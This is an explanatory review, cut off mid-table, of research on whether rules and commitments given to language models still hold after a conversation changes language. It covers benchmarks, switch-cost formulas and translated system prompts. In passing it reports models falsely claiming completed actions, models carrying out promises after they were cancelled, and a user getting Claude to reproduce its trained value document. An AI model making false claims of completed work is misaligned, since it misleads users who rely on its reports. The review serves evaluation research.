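# Do commitments made in one language still bind a model after the conversation changes language?

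## What does it mean for a model to be bound by something said in another language?

The leading large language models can converse in many languages, and people who speak several often start a conversation in one and continue in another. Suppose a user writes in English: "List some theories of social inequality. From now on, keep every list item to four words at most." The model replies with "Class struggle", "Systemic racism" and so on. The user then asks, in Spanish, for a list of values that families pass on to their children. The user never withdrew the rule, so items such as "Respeto a los mayores" (respect for elders) would keep it, while full-sentence items of more than four words would break it. Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026), in *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, used an exchange much like this one to illustrate their experiment on conversations that change language.

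The four-word rule is a commitment, meaning a requirement that a conversation or a developer has placed on the model, or that the model has accepted, and that holds until someone changes or withdraws it. This definition draws on *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026), which requires a persistent constraint to stay active across turns, be separate from the current task, always allow an acceptable answer, and lapse only when the user updates or revokes it. For example, a request to suggest only Spanish restaurants for the rest of a search is a commitment, which the user can later revise by allowing French ones, whereas a request to find a Spanish restaurant ends once the model has found one.

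Real instructions are often less clear. "Max four words per theory" could apply to one list or to every list after it. If a test is scored on the broader reading, a model that follows a sensible narrow reading will fail. A change of language makes the scope even less clear, since a model could treat it as the start of a new task. Instructions used to test language switches therefore need an explicit scope, like the "from now on" above.

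A model also has to stop following a rule when the user withdraws it, and a test that only adds rules can't detect a failure to do so. *StateWise* (2026) trains models on dialogues in which the user can add, amend or revoke rules, and its persistence score is the fraction of currently active rules that a reply satisfies. *Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) examines whether withdrawn rules still affect what a model writes. In its coding tasks, the user asked for several extra helper functions and later cancelled one of them. A small model, Qwen3-8B, still wrote the cancelled function in 1.1% of cases when the user had set two such rules and in 40.3% when the user had set eight. Two stronger models hardly ever did.

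To say that a rule "binds" a model means here only that the model's behaviour follows it. The word implies nothing about a sense of obligation. Zhu's method makes the idea measurable. It first estimates adherence, the probability that an output passes a check for the rule. It then swaps the text of the rule for a neutral placeholder of the same length and estimates the probability again:

effect of the rule = P(pass, with the rule) − P(pass, with the placeholder)

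If a model keeps list items within four words 95% of the time with the rule and 90% of the time without it, the rule has little effect. If the model's Spanish lists are wordier by default than its English ones, equal adherence in both languages would mean that the rule had a larger effect in Spanish.

### Five kinds of commitment

User instructions, like the four-word limit, are the plainest kind. User corrections come after the model has produced something. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, tested whether two commercial models kept following a correction. The researchers asked for a shopping-cart module, then told the models to store all money as whole numbers of the smallest unit (cents, say, instead of fractions of a dollar). Next they made an unrelated request, for a way to find the three most expensive items, and checked whether later code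 still followed the rule. A correction can also concern a fact, as when a user points out that a meeting is on Tuesday and expects the model to use that day from then on.

A model is also bound by what it has said. If it wrote that a train leaves at nine, it should not say ten two turns later because the user has switched to Spanish. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026), a benchmark in ten languages, has separate categories for retaining instructions and for staying coherent with the model's own earlier statements.

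*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) represents a promise as ⟨A, y, φ, α⟩, which means that agent A owes person y the action α once condition φ holds. If the model in the opening example had answered "Will do", A would be the model, y the user, φ the arrival of a request for a list, and α the writing of short items. Only y, someone y has named, or someone the operator's policy authorises can release the model from the promise. The tuple doesn't include language, so on this account a user who asked for short items in English can cancel the request in Spanish, but just switching to Spanish doesn't cancel it.

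Even when a conversation stays in one language, models do not reliably drop a promise after being released from it. In Wei and colleagues' simulated team chats, Qwen3.5-9B still carried out its promise in 69% of runs after the person it had made the promise to directly cancelled it. The model had often acknowledged the cancellation a few turns earlier. A larger model from the same family never carried out a cancelled promise.

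Some promises fail simply because nothing in the model's tools or surrounding software could carry them out. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call these promises empty. An example is a promise to send a reminder tomorrow, made by a chatbot that runs only when someone writes to it. Four mid-sized open-weight models, which anyone can download, made empty promises or false claims of completed action in 45.9% of replies when they had no tools and no description of their own set-up; a frontier model did so in 4.4%. A promise to keep list items short doesn't have this problem, because the user's next message runs the model again with the promise in the preceding text.

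Developers set commitments through the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. OpenAI's *Create a conversation* states that developer and system instructions take precedence over the user's. A developer may write the system prompt in English for users who write in Thai. The instructions and the user's messages are then in different languages from the first turn, even though no one has switched.

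Rules learned in training need not appear in the conversation. In late 2025, as Willison recounts in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Richard Weiss got Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values that was not in its system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that the document had been part of training, and in January 2026 it published the full text as *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues. The text describes how Anthropic intends the model to behave, but only tests can show whether a given model behaves that way in English, let alone in every other language.

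### Text and weights

Instructions, corrections, system-prompt rules and the model's own statements are all text. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes an interface that keeps nothing between requests, so the developer normally sends the whole conversation each time. The model generates its next reply from the English rule, its own English list and the new Spanish question together. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer ways to store a conversation on their servers so the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the model still works from the earlier turns. OpenAI, for example, charges for every previous turn in a chain as input even when the developer sends only the latest message, according to its *Conversation state*.

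Switching languages does not delete earlier text from the conversation. When a model stops following a rule after the user switches to Spanish, the rule is normally still in the model's input, word for word, so the explanation has to lie in how the model used it. Long conversations are an exception. Each model has a context window, a limit on the amount of text in one request, and software may cut or condense the early turns to stay within it. A rule from the first message can be lost this way in any language, which is a reason to keep test conversations well below the limit.

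Trained rules are stored in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and ordinary use leaves unchanged. Knowledge edits are small, targeted changes to those weights, meant to replace one stored fact, such as the name of a country's president. The same weights handle every language, but a fact edited using an English sentence may not come out the same in Spanish. An edit lasts until someone changes the weights again, but it affects a Spanish answer only if the Spanish question uses the part of the computation that the edit altered. A user's correction lasts only as long as the conversation, but the model can work from its exact wording, which an edit doesn't supply.

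### Three languages in one exchange

The rule, the user's latest message and the reply can each be in a different language. In the opening example, the rule is in English and the other two are in Spanish. If the model had answered the Spanish question with short items in English, it would have kept the four-word rule but probably annoyed the user. Replying in the wrong language is a separate failure and needs its own score, language fidelity, which is the share of replies written in the language of the user's latest message.

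A language switch is a change of language between one turn of a conversation and the next. In this report, code-switching means mixing languages within a single message or sentence, though linguists often use the word for both. Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bilingual*, had 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and the Creole Papiamentu/o, hold two short conversations with a chatbot. Depending on the topic and the model behind the chatbot, between 28% and 67% of the students changed language at least once in a conversation. Only 1.6% to 3.2% of their messages mixed languages. The sample is small and the chatbot always opened in English, but these users clearly switched languages between turns more often than they mixed them within a message. Switching between turns is also what raises the question of whether an earlier rule still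 applies.

Translating a whole conversation into Spanish puts the rule, the message and the reply all in Spanish, so it tests how well a model follows a rule when everything is in that language. A model might do well on the all-English and all-Spanish versions and still break the rule when the rule is in one language and the question is in the other.

### Recall and compliance

A model may recall a rule well enough to restate it when asked but not comply with it in its next answer, and the gap between recall and compliance can be large. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with firm constraints, then pressed them over several turns to make their proposals more novel and more elaborate. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation,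 so that the restatement would not serve as a reminder in the main one.

The restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, but many proposals still failed to comply. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of pressured runs that combined a correct restatement with a non-compliant proposal ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. However, about nine in ten of the failures Opus found were constraints that the proposal stretched but didn't plainly break, and every model had a higher failure rate when GPT-5.4 was the judge. The brief also stayed in the context throughout, so a correct restatement shows that the model could find the rule and repeat it, but is only weak evidence of memory.

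The same gap between recalling a rule and following it could easily appear after a change of language, which Kruthof's experiment did not involve. A user might ask in Spanish what the limit was, get the answer "cuatro palabras" (four words), and then receive a list of twelve-word items. Anyone who tested only recall would conclude that the rule still held.

### Switch cost

Models often perform better in one language than in another, so a poor score after a switch need not be the fault of the switch. Switch cost corrects for this. It is the score in a conversation that changes language, minus the average score of the same conversation held wholly in each of the two languages. For a move from English to Spanish:

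switch cost = S(English→Spanish) − [S(English) + S(Spanish)] / 2

S can be any score, such as the percentage of replies that keep the rule. A negative result means a loss. Kim and colleagues ran each conversation in English, in a second language, and with a final switch in either direction, so their design provides all the necessary terms. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* presents a 2026 benchmark that similarly compares conversations that one model hands over to another with conversations that have no handover.

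Here is an invented example.

| Conversation | Replies that keep the rule |
|---|---|
| All English | 90% |
| All Spanish | 80% |
| English, then Spanish | 76% |
| Spanish, then English | 88% |

The two single-language scores average 85%. Relative to that average, switching from English to Spanish lowers the score by 9 points, and switching from Spanish to English raises it by 3. Comparing the English-to-Spanish score of 76% with the all-English score of 90% would give a loss of 14 points, but much of that loss reflects weaker performance in Spanish.

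The formula does not completely remove that weakness. If the final language alone determined the score, the switched conversations would score 80% and 90%, giving switch costs of −5 and +5 points even though switching itself did no harm. Averaging the two directions cancels the effect of the final language. The average in the table is −3 points, which is a better estimate of the effect of switching than either figure alone.

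### Rules that belong to a language

Some rules should produce different behaviour when the language changes, even though the rule itself stays the same. "Answer in the language of my latest message" requires English after an English message and Spanish after a Spanish one. "Reply in Spanish" still applies when the user goes back to English. A correct Spanish reply to an English message lowers the model's language fidelity score, so testers have to exclude such cases from that measure.

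Other rules don't make clear whether they are tied to a particular language. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* gives the example of a system prompt that tells the model to speak only in formal English, and a user who wants French. The developer may have cared about the English or only about the formality. The paper proposes that the developer clarify this by adding that the rule holds even if users write in another language.

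*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the company's rules for its models, describes an ordering that can help when user instructions conflict. At equal authority, explicit instructions override implicit ones, and if that doesn't settle the conflict, later instructions override earlier ones. A message in Spanish is at most an implicit request for a Spanish reply, so it should not override a user's explicit "always answer in English". It also contains no request, even an implicit one, for longer list items.

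Some rules have no exact equivalent in another language. Chinese characters have no upper and lower case, so a model that has agreed to put headings in capital letters cannot do so in Chinese. Bold type might serve if the user wanted emphasis, but the model can't tell that from the rule alone. Even the four-word limit changes a little in translation. "Class struggle" is two words in English, three in Spanish ("lucha de clases") and one in German ("Klassenkampf"), while Chinese puts no spaces between words, so the count depends on where the reader divides them. A limit on the number of items in a list changes much less between languages.

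## Does the same rule bind a model equally firmly in every language?

To measure how much a change of language weakens a rule, testers also need scores from conversations that stay in one language, because a model may drop the rule there too. Several studies provide such scores or close substitutes. Most keep the whole conversation in one language, and one pairs a translated system prompt with a user who writes only in English. None has a user who changes language partway, so none tests switching directly.

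### How long a rule lasts

Zhu and Yuan built StateTrack-Bench to measure how long models follow persistent constraints. In each test conversation, the user sets one rule, such as that every response must have exactly three bullet points. The user then asks several related questions that never repeat the rule but make it harder to keep, such as a request to explain the pros and cons of each approach. The rules cover numerical limits, formats, personas, facts to remember and conditional policies. Zhu and Yuan tested seven models at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12, with 125 answers per model. An answer passes only if it both does what the user has just asked and keeps the rule.

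Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 62.4% of the time, DeepSeek-v4-Flash 100%, and the other five models between 90.4% and 98.4%. Conversation length made little difference on average, with a pass rate of 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. A sharp drop just after a change of language would therefore stand out in most of these models. It would be harder to spot in Gemini, whose pass rate fell from 64% to 54% over the same turns without a change of language.

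Zhu and Yuan then took each of the 79 failures and asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to restate the rule. It could do so in 70 cases (88.6%). Gemini accounted for 47 of the failures, but the share is still 84.4% without Gemini. So models sometimes break rules they can restate, both in ordinary friendly conversation and under the kind of pressure Kruthof applied.

The recall figures are less reliable than they look, because a recall question partly measures whether a model will agree to repeat its instructions. In a smaller check with ten answers per model, Gemini never restated the rule and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so once, although Claude kept the rule in six of its ten answers. In one case, Claude ended its answer with a word count in brackets, as the user had asked, and then refused to say what the rule was.

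The scoring also has problems. GPT-5.4 graded the answers and was also one of the models under test, though Claude and Gemini agreed with more than 90% of its verdicts on a sample of 200. The scores by type of rule don't match the totals. GPT-5.4-mini averages 89.0% across the five types, but its overall score is 98.4%.

A follow-up experiment used automatic checks and left Gemini out. At turn 50, the other six models could restate every numerical rule but kept only 19 of 24 (79.2%). All five failures were on rules that required the model to count something in its own answer. The four-word limit in the opening example is such a rule, so a test of language switching that uses word limits would pick up some failures unrelated to language.

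Zhu and Yuan also tried a remedy they call structured state anchoring. At every turn, software adds a list of the active rules to the model's input. It also rewrites each rule in a form that a program or a judge can check, checks the answer, and allows up to two retries. This raised Gemini's score at turn 12 from 54.0% to 78.4% and Claude's from 88.0% to 96.0%. Adding the list alone made the text about 13% longer and recovered 62% of the lost compliance.

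A list can do harm if it is out of date. In 35 conversations where the user had changed or cancelled a rule, models wrongly followed the old version once with no list, 26 times with a list that still contained it, and never with a corrected list. Anchoring might help bilingual users a good deal, because it puts the rule next to the latest message and could translate it. But the software would have to notice when someone cancels an English rule in Spanish, which Zhu and Yuan did not test.

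### Whole conversations in other languages

Zhu and Yuan translated 30 of their scenarios into Chinese and Japanese, and native speakers checked the translations. GPT-5.4 passed 28 scenarios in English (93.3%), 27 in Chinese (90.0%) and 26 in Japanese (86.7%), so each drop in its score reflects a single scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 27, 26 and 25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 19, 17 and 16.

All three models show the same order, which hints at a real effect. However, they all answered the same 30 scenarios, so a single awkward translation could have lowered each model's score by a point. Zhu and Yuan suggest that Chinese numeral classifiers, the measure words that go between a number and a noun, may explain a 5.6-point drop on numerical rules. With six numerical scenarios and three models, that drop amounts to one answer out of 18.

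Larger multilingual tests began with *Multi-IF* by He, Jin and colleagues (2024), who translated English instructions into seven other languages and arranged them in 4,501 three-turn conversations. All 14 models they tested failed more often with each added turn, and error rates were generally higher in Hindi, Russian and Chinese.

*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* is a more recent comparison that uses 354 conversations, each in ten languages and in both text and speech. In 95 of them, the final answer must follow an instruction from an earlier turn, and in 77 it must be consistent with what the assistant said before. The table gives the percentage of individual criteria that the models met given text input.

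| Model | Instruction retention, English | Instruction retention, average of nine other languages | Self-coherence, English | Self-coherence, average of nine other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.0 | 85.6 | 78.5 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 88.1 | 85.5 | 80.1 | 80.5 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 86.3 | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.6 | 75.5 | 76.7 | 75.5 |
| Doubao Seed Lite | 78.1 | 74.8 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
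| Qwen3.5 Omni | 66.9 | 65.5 | 77.0 | 71.4 |

All six models retained instructions better in English, by between 1.4 and 5.4 points. Some of that gap may come from translation, since the conversations were originally in English. These are averages, and scores differ widely between languages. Qwen3.8 scored 88.8% in Spanish, slightly above its English score, and 76.3% in Thai. A test of Qwen3.8 switching from English to Spanish would therefore start from almost equal baselines, while a test with Thai would start from baselines 12 points apart.

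Self-coherence shows no such English advantage. Three models did very slightly better outside English, and only Qwen3.5 did much worse. This is mildly encouraging for commitments a model makes through its own statements, like the train time it has already given. The evidence is indirect, though, because the earlier assistant turns are fixed text, so each model had to be consistent with statements attributed to it that it had not written.

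Speech can make a small language gap much larger. When the user's turns were text, Meta's Muse-Spark 1.2 met 86.3% of the instruction-retention criteria in English and 81.2% in Japanese. When they were audio, it met 66.9% in English and 36.1% in Japanese. Qwen3.8 lost only about two points in Japanese. Much of Muse-Spark's difficulty came from the earlier turns, where users set their rules. Across all the conversations, replacing the earlier audio with the model's own transcripts raised its success rate by 20.1 points, while transcribing only the latest message raised it by 6.2.

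Human speakers recorded the English audio and a speech synthesiser produced the rest, but Muse-Spark did about as well on synthetic English as on the human recordings. A spoken test of language switching would also need a text version, because trouble understanding speech could otherwise look like a failure to keep the rule.

### Translation can cause failures of its own

In *Marco-Bench-MIF*, Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) adapted 541 single prompts for 30 languages. The prompts come from IFEval, an English benchmark of instructions that a program can check. They changed rules that made no sense in the new language, such as a rule about capital letters in Chinese. They also localised the content, so a story about Thanksgiving might become one about Diwali for Indian readers.

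Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, averaged 90.3% in English, 87.0% in Spanish, 82.4% in Chinese and 62.3% in Yoruba. That model is now several generations old, so the exact scores matter less than the drop from one language to another. Tests that cover only widely used languages can miss most of that drop.

For five of the languages, Zeng and colleagues also made a plain machine-translated version of the prompts. They report in their abstract that machine translation underestimates accuracy by 7–22%, but their detailed results show a smaller effect. In Arabic and Chinese, the two versions gave nearly the same scores. In Yoruba, when models had to satisfy every instruction in a prompt, they averaged 22.13% on the localised prompts and 19.77% on the machine-translated ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7.1 points lower in Yoruba on the machine-translated prompts than on the localised ones.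 That error is worth correcting, but it is much smaller than the 28-point gap between Claude's English and Yoruba scores.

*M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025) tested models in French, Japanese and Spanish, including on instructions specific to each language. Scores varied widely with both the language and the type of instruction, so a model's average score in Japanese may be a poor guide to how well it follows a particular rule in Japanese.

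Sometimes a scoring error makes a model appear to fail in other languages. This happened with GPT-OSS-120B in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of tool-using agents. The researchers traced the apparent failure to a single text-matching pattern in their scoring script.

*IFMTBench* (2026) isolates the effect of the rules' language more cleanly than these broad comparisons do. Models translate a text between a fixed pair of languages, following rules about how to do it, and only the language of the rules changes, across seven languages. On this task, the language of the rules hardly mattered for a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose scores stayed within 3.3% of one another. The scores of a very small model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, varied by 26.9%. When each prompt contained several rules, the variation was 1.2% for Gemini and 53.8% for Qwen.

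### A translated system prompt

*Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026) reports much larger effects for some individual rules. Earlier work, including *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), compared whole system prompts across languages. Mason split one prompt into its separate instructions and tested those.

The prompt came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and Mason divided it into 56 blocks. Gemini Flash 2.0 translated them into Mandarin, French and Spanish. Mason could remove 22 blocks without breaking the assistant's tools or its security rules, and wrote one test message for each. The user always wrote in English. Four models answered every message three times, and each answer received a score from 0 to 1.

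| Model | English prompt | Mandarin prompt | French prompt | Spanish prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.853 | 0.783 | 0.774 | 0.736 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.755 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.799 | 0.786 | 0.771 | 0.757 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.726 | 0.819 | 0.753 | 0.788 |

Three of the models did best with the English prompt. Mistral did better with the translations, scoring 0.062 higher in Spanish and 0.093 higher in Mandarin than in English. So these results don't support the claim that translating a system prompt generally weakens it.

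A few rules account for much of the difference in scores between languages. One tells the assistant not to use TodoWrite, its to-do list tool, while committing code (saving a set of changes to the project's history). Haiku scored 1.00 on this rule in English and 0.00 in Mandarin. Because there are only 22 tests, this one change equals about two-thirds of Haiku's overall drop in Mandarin.

Another rule tells the assistant to hand complex analysis to a helper called Explore. The Spanish translation turned the name into the verb "explorar", and Haiku's score fell from 1.00 to 0.22. Losing the name accounts for about 30% of Haiku's drop in Spanish. Translation could also help by accident. The Mandarin version put the word "prefer" in bold in a rule about searching, and Haiku's score rose from 0.50 to 1.00.

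Mason next removed the 22 blocks one at a time to see how the rules affected each other. Removing any block lowered Haiku's overall score in English, but usually raised it in Spanish. For example, removing the rule against time estimates lowered the score by 0.140 in English and raised it by 0.078 in Spanish. Mason concludes that the instructions reinforce each other in English but interfere with each other in Spanish.

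That conclusion is shaky, because all the effects in each language are measured against a single score on the complete prompt. If Haiku happened to score unusually high on the complete English prompt, every removal would look harmful, and if it scored unusually low on the complete Spanish one, most removals would look helpful. When Mason removed blocks in pairs, the average effect was −0.116 in English but only +0.010 in Spanish, which is closer to no effect than to competition. Mason did not run a statistical test of the difference between the languages, and these experiments used only Haiku.

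The study also uses one system prompt, and no native speaker checked the translations. The three trials ran at temperature zero, where a model gives nearly the same output each time, so the second and third add little to the first. The model graded its own answers on some tests, and Mason gives the number of these tests as 7 in one place and 18 in another. Mason also reports conflicting results for Gemini on the TodoWrite rule, with a Mandarin score of 1.00 in one passage and a score of 0.00 for every language in another.

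Mason's set-up also can't isolate the effect of switching languages, because the user always wrote in English and there was no all-Spanish conversation for comparison. Haiku's lower score could come from following Spanish rules less well, or from having to combine Spanish rules with English messages. *TOD-ProcBench* (2025) tests the reverse mismatch, which is probably more common in real products, by keeping a customer-service agent's instructions in English and translating the conversations into six languages.

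### Social force or clearer wording?

Mason then rewrote the TodoWrite rule. The original described a workflow, with several things to do and avoid during a commit. The new version was a flat list of each item's status, along the lines of "Disabled: TodoWrite, Task tools". For each model, Mason calculated the variance in the score on this rule across the four languages. The rewrite cut the average variance by 81%, from 0.157 to 0.029 (p = 0.029), and raised Haiku's Mandarin score from 0.00 to 1.00. Scores on the 21 other tests barely changed.

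Mason gives a social explanation. "NEVER use TodoWrite" exercises authority, and commands carry different force in different speech communities. On this account, a model trained on many languages has learned those differences. "TodoWrite: disabled" only states a fact, so it should work equally well in every language.

The rewrite may also just have been clearer. It replaced a command with a statement and complicated conditions with a list at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. Mason tried another layout, a bracketed block containing a short list, which reduced the variance by 38%, but that result was not statistically significant. With one rule and four models, the gap between 38% and 81% could be due to grammar, layout or chance.

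Mason's own classification of the 22 rules suggests that the main problem is clarity rather than the force of a command. Half the rules are "procedural", meaning conditional workflows like "When X, do Y not Z", and half are "declarative", a group that includes direct orders like "Do X" and "Don't do X". Scores for the procedural rules varied 2.9 times as much across languages as scores for the declarative rules. If the force of a command were the main problem, the direct orders should have been unstable too, but as a group they were not.

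The social explanation also has trouble predicting which models will fail in which languages. Mistral followed the prompt better in Spanish than in English, but Haiku struggled with the same Spanish commands. Mason doesn't separately measure how forceful a command sounds in Spanish or Mandarin, so register could explain almost any pattern after the fact.

Individual scores can also change a lot for mundane reasons. Mason padded the Mandarin text with neutral filler to match the length of the English, to check whether the difference in length explained the results. Haiku's score on the Explore rule fell from 1.0 to 0.28. If filler can change a score that much, a jump from 0 to 1 after a rewrite could happen without a social cause.

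Mason's best evidence is that rewriting some rules seemed to change the effects of others. After Mason turned three of the Spanish commands into statements and repeated the removals, three unrewritten blocks also moved from competing to cooperating. The effect of removing the rule against "backwards-compatibility hacks", for example, went from +0.123 to −0.267. Making one rule clearer would not obviously do this, but easing a general build-up of commands might. However, the new prompt also has a new starting score, and a shift in that score would move many of the differences together. The rewriting may also have changed what the rules meant. "Debes usar proactivamente" (you must use proactively) became "Estado: disponible" (status: available), which doesn't require anyone to use the tool.

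Zhu and Yuan's results barely support the social account. They reworded 50 of their rules in three ways, varying, among other things, whether a rule was a command or a statement, and every model's score changed by less than four points. Mason could reply that English is the language in which commands already work well.

Clarity seems the better explanation for now. In a fair test, native speakers of each language would write every rule four ways, as a command and as a statement, each in both a conditional sentence and a flat list. If the statements held up better across languages even with the same layout, Mason would have a strong case. If the lists did better whether they used commands or statements, the social explanation would be unnecessary. Developers can write short, self-contained rules and keep tool names untranslated without waiting for the answer.

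## What happens to an earlier instruction when the user changes language?

The most direct test of a language switch so far is the experiment by Kim and colleagues that supplied the four-word example. In each switched conversation, the user changes language in the final message, and the researchers check whether the reply still respects what came before. They concluded in March 2026 that switching does not significantly harm accuracy. However, their figures are also consistent with a moderate loss in some models, and show very large differences in which language the models reply in.

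Earlier expectations were more pessimistic. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on multi-turn conversation, reported that changing languages often makes models lose track of what earlier words refer to, or reply in the wrong language. The new experiment gives much clearer evidence of wrong-language replies than of models losing track of references.

### How the experiment worked

Kim and colleagues used 182 conversations from *MultiChallenge* (2025), an English benchmark built to be hard for the leading models of its time. Only 69 of these contain a commitment. In those, the user gives a general instruction at the start and expects the model to follow it throughout. The other 113 test whether the model uses what the user has said about themselves, as when someone mentions a nut allergy and later asks for dessert ideas.

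Kim and colleagues translated all 182 conversations into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. They ran each conversation entirely in English, entirely in the other language, in English with the last user message in the other language, and the reverse. They tested switches between two non-English languages separately. The earlier turns, including the assistant's replies, were fixed text, so a model wrote only the final reply.

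GPT-4o scored each reply for task accuracy by answering a yes-or-no question written for that conversation, such as whether every list item has at most four words. GPT-4o-mini scored language fidelity by checking whether the reply was in the language of the last message.

### Accuracy after a switch

The table gives task accuracy as a percentage. Every column except the all-English one is an average over the four other languages.

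| Model | All English | English, then the other | The other, then English | All in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 52.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 70.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.4 | 48.9 | 49.9 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.0 | 42.9 | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| Command R+ | 15.9 | 15.0 | 11.4 | 11.3 |

These models failed many conversations even without a language switch, and none did drastically worse after one. Smaller effects are easier to see as the difference, given here in percentage points, between a model's score after a switch and the average of its two single-language scores.

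| Model | Into the other language | Back to English | Average of both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +1.3 | −5.4 | −2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −2.5 | −1.6 | −2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −2.3 | −7.5 | −4.9 |
| Command R+ | +1.4 | −2.2 | −0.4 |

Switching from English to another language had little effect on any model, but switching back to English lowered all five scores. Gemini's drop was equivalent to less than one conversation out of 182.

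DeepSeek has the largest loss, but much of it may not come from switching. The model scored almost ten points lower in the other languages than in English. After a switch back to English, most of the conversation is still in the other language, and DeepSeek's score of 37.6% is only 2.6 points below its score when everything was in that language. It may do worse whenever it has to work from a long stretch of non-English text. Averaging the two directions of switching removes most of that effect and leaves a loss of 4.9 points, based on a single run of each condition.

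Weakness in one language can't explain GPT-5's drop to 52.5%, which is below both its English score and its score in the other languages. The drop is equivalent to about ten conversations out of 182 and appears in all four languages, from about 2 points for German to 8 for Spanish. Kim and colleagues ran the Spanish-to-English condition three times, and GPT-5 averaged 50.2%, so its low score there was not a single unlucky run. But they don't report repeat runs of the comparison conversations, where GPT-5 scored 57.1% in English and 57.7% in Spanish.

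GPT-5 loses accuracy when it has to apply a Spanish instruction while writing in English, but it had no trouble applying English instructions while writing in Spanish. Gemini also replied in English in about three-quarters of the conversations that switched back, with almost no loss of accuracy. If working across languages causes GPT-5's loss, it does so only when the instruction is in Spanish and the reply is in English.

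When the user switched back to English, Opus and Command R+ nearly always kept replying in the other language. Their accuracy stayed close to what it was when the whole conversation was in that language, though Command R+'s accuracy was already too low to fall much.

### Why the numbers don't settle it

GPT-5's answers vary a good deal from run to run. Only 66.5% of conversations received the same verdict in all three Spanish-to-English runs. That much instability should move the total score by about 2.5 points between runs, although these three totals happened to be closer together. Gemini's verdicts were steadier, at 77.5%, but its total had a standard deviation of 3.0 points. A two-point gap in one condition is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. GPT-5's loss of 5.4 points is more substantial because it averages over four languages, but all four are compared with the same single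 English run.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* shows why both sides of a comparison need repeat runs. It compared the steps tool-using agents took when given the same task twice in one language and once in another. With ordinary random variation in the output, similarity was 0.70 within a language and 0.60 between languages. With randomness turned down to a minimum, it was 0.84 within a language and 0.61 between them, so the random variation had hidden more than half of the language effect. The language never changed during a task, but noisy baselines could also hide a loss caused by switching language, or create the appearance of one.

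Kim and colleagues also tested a system-prompt rule telling models to reply in the user's latest language, and the results give a rough idea of how easily their scores move. GPT-5's accuracy after a switch back to English rose from 52.5% to 55.1%, although it replied in English about as often as before. For switches from Chinese to English, its accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.7%. When users switched out of English, Opus's accuracy rose from 48.9% to 52.7%, again with almost no change in reply language.

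Adding one rule about reply language raised accuracy by roughly as much as some of the switches had lowered it. The rule may have helped the models follow the user's requests in general, or the scores may move by a few points whenever the prompt changes. With the rule, GPT-5's loss on switching back would be 2.8 points instead of 5.4, but the 2.8 figure compares conversations that had the rule with baselines that didn't.

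These results don't settle whether switching languages is harmful. The difference was not significant, but a study of this size could easily miss a loss of three or four points. GPT-5's score dropped, but the drop shrinks by half after a change that should have been irrelevant. A small loss for some models when users return to English seems more likely than none at all.

### Were the lost points about rules?

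Kim and colleagues report one accuracy score for all 182 conversations, without separating instruction retention from memory of user information, so the score doesn't show how well a model kept earlier instructions. If all of GPT-5's 5.4-point loss came from the 69 conversations with instructions, its score on those would have fallen by about 14 points. If it all came from the 113 conversations about the user, GPT-5 would have followed its instructions as well as before. The published averages fit either case, and they would also fit a fall in one category and a rise in the other.

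The two categories probably behave differently, because a word limit or a rule about capital letters can mean something different in another language, while a user's nut allergy stays the same. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes the building of a company's in-house language model, includes a Russian version of MultiChallenge. Its researchers had to adapt 21 of the criteria for instruction retention, about three in ten, but none of those for memory of user information. Kim and colleagues don't mention a similar step, so some of their scores in other languages may rest on criteria that suit only English.

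The judge, GPT-4o, also adds some uncertainty. Its verdicts agree with human raters 93% of the time under MultiChallenge's scoring method, which would mean about a dozen disputed verdicts in each set of 182. These errors would distort comparisons between conditions only if they differed between them, for example if GPT-4o were more lenient when reading Arabic. GPT-5 scored 61.0% in all-Arabic conversations and 57.1% in English ones, which could mean that it is better at these tasks in Arabic or that GPT-4o judges Arabic less strictly.

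### Following the latest message or staying with the conversation

The differences in reply language, however, are far too large to be noise. When a whole conversation was in one language, every model replied in that language at least 98% of the time. The next table shows how often the models used the language of the latest message after a switch, averaged over the four languages.

| Model | After a switch out of English (%) | After a switch back to English (%) |
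|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6 | 95.1 |
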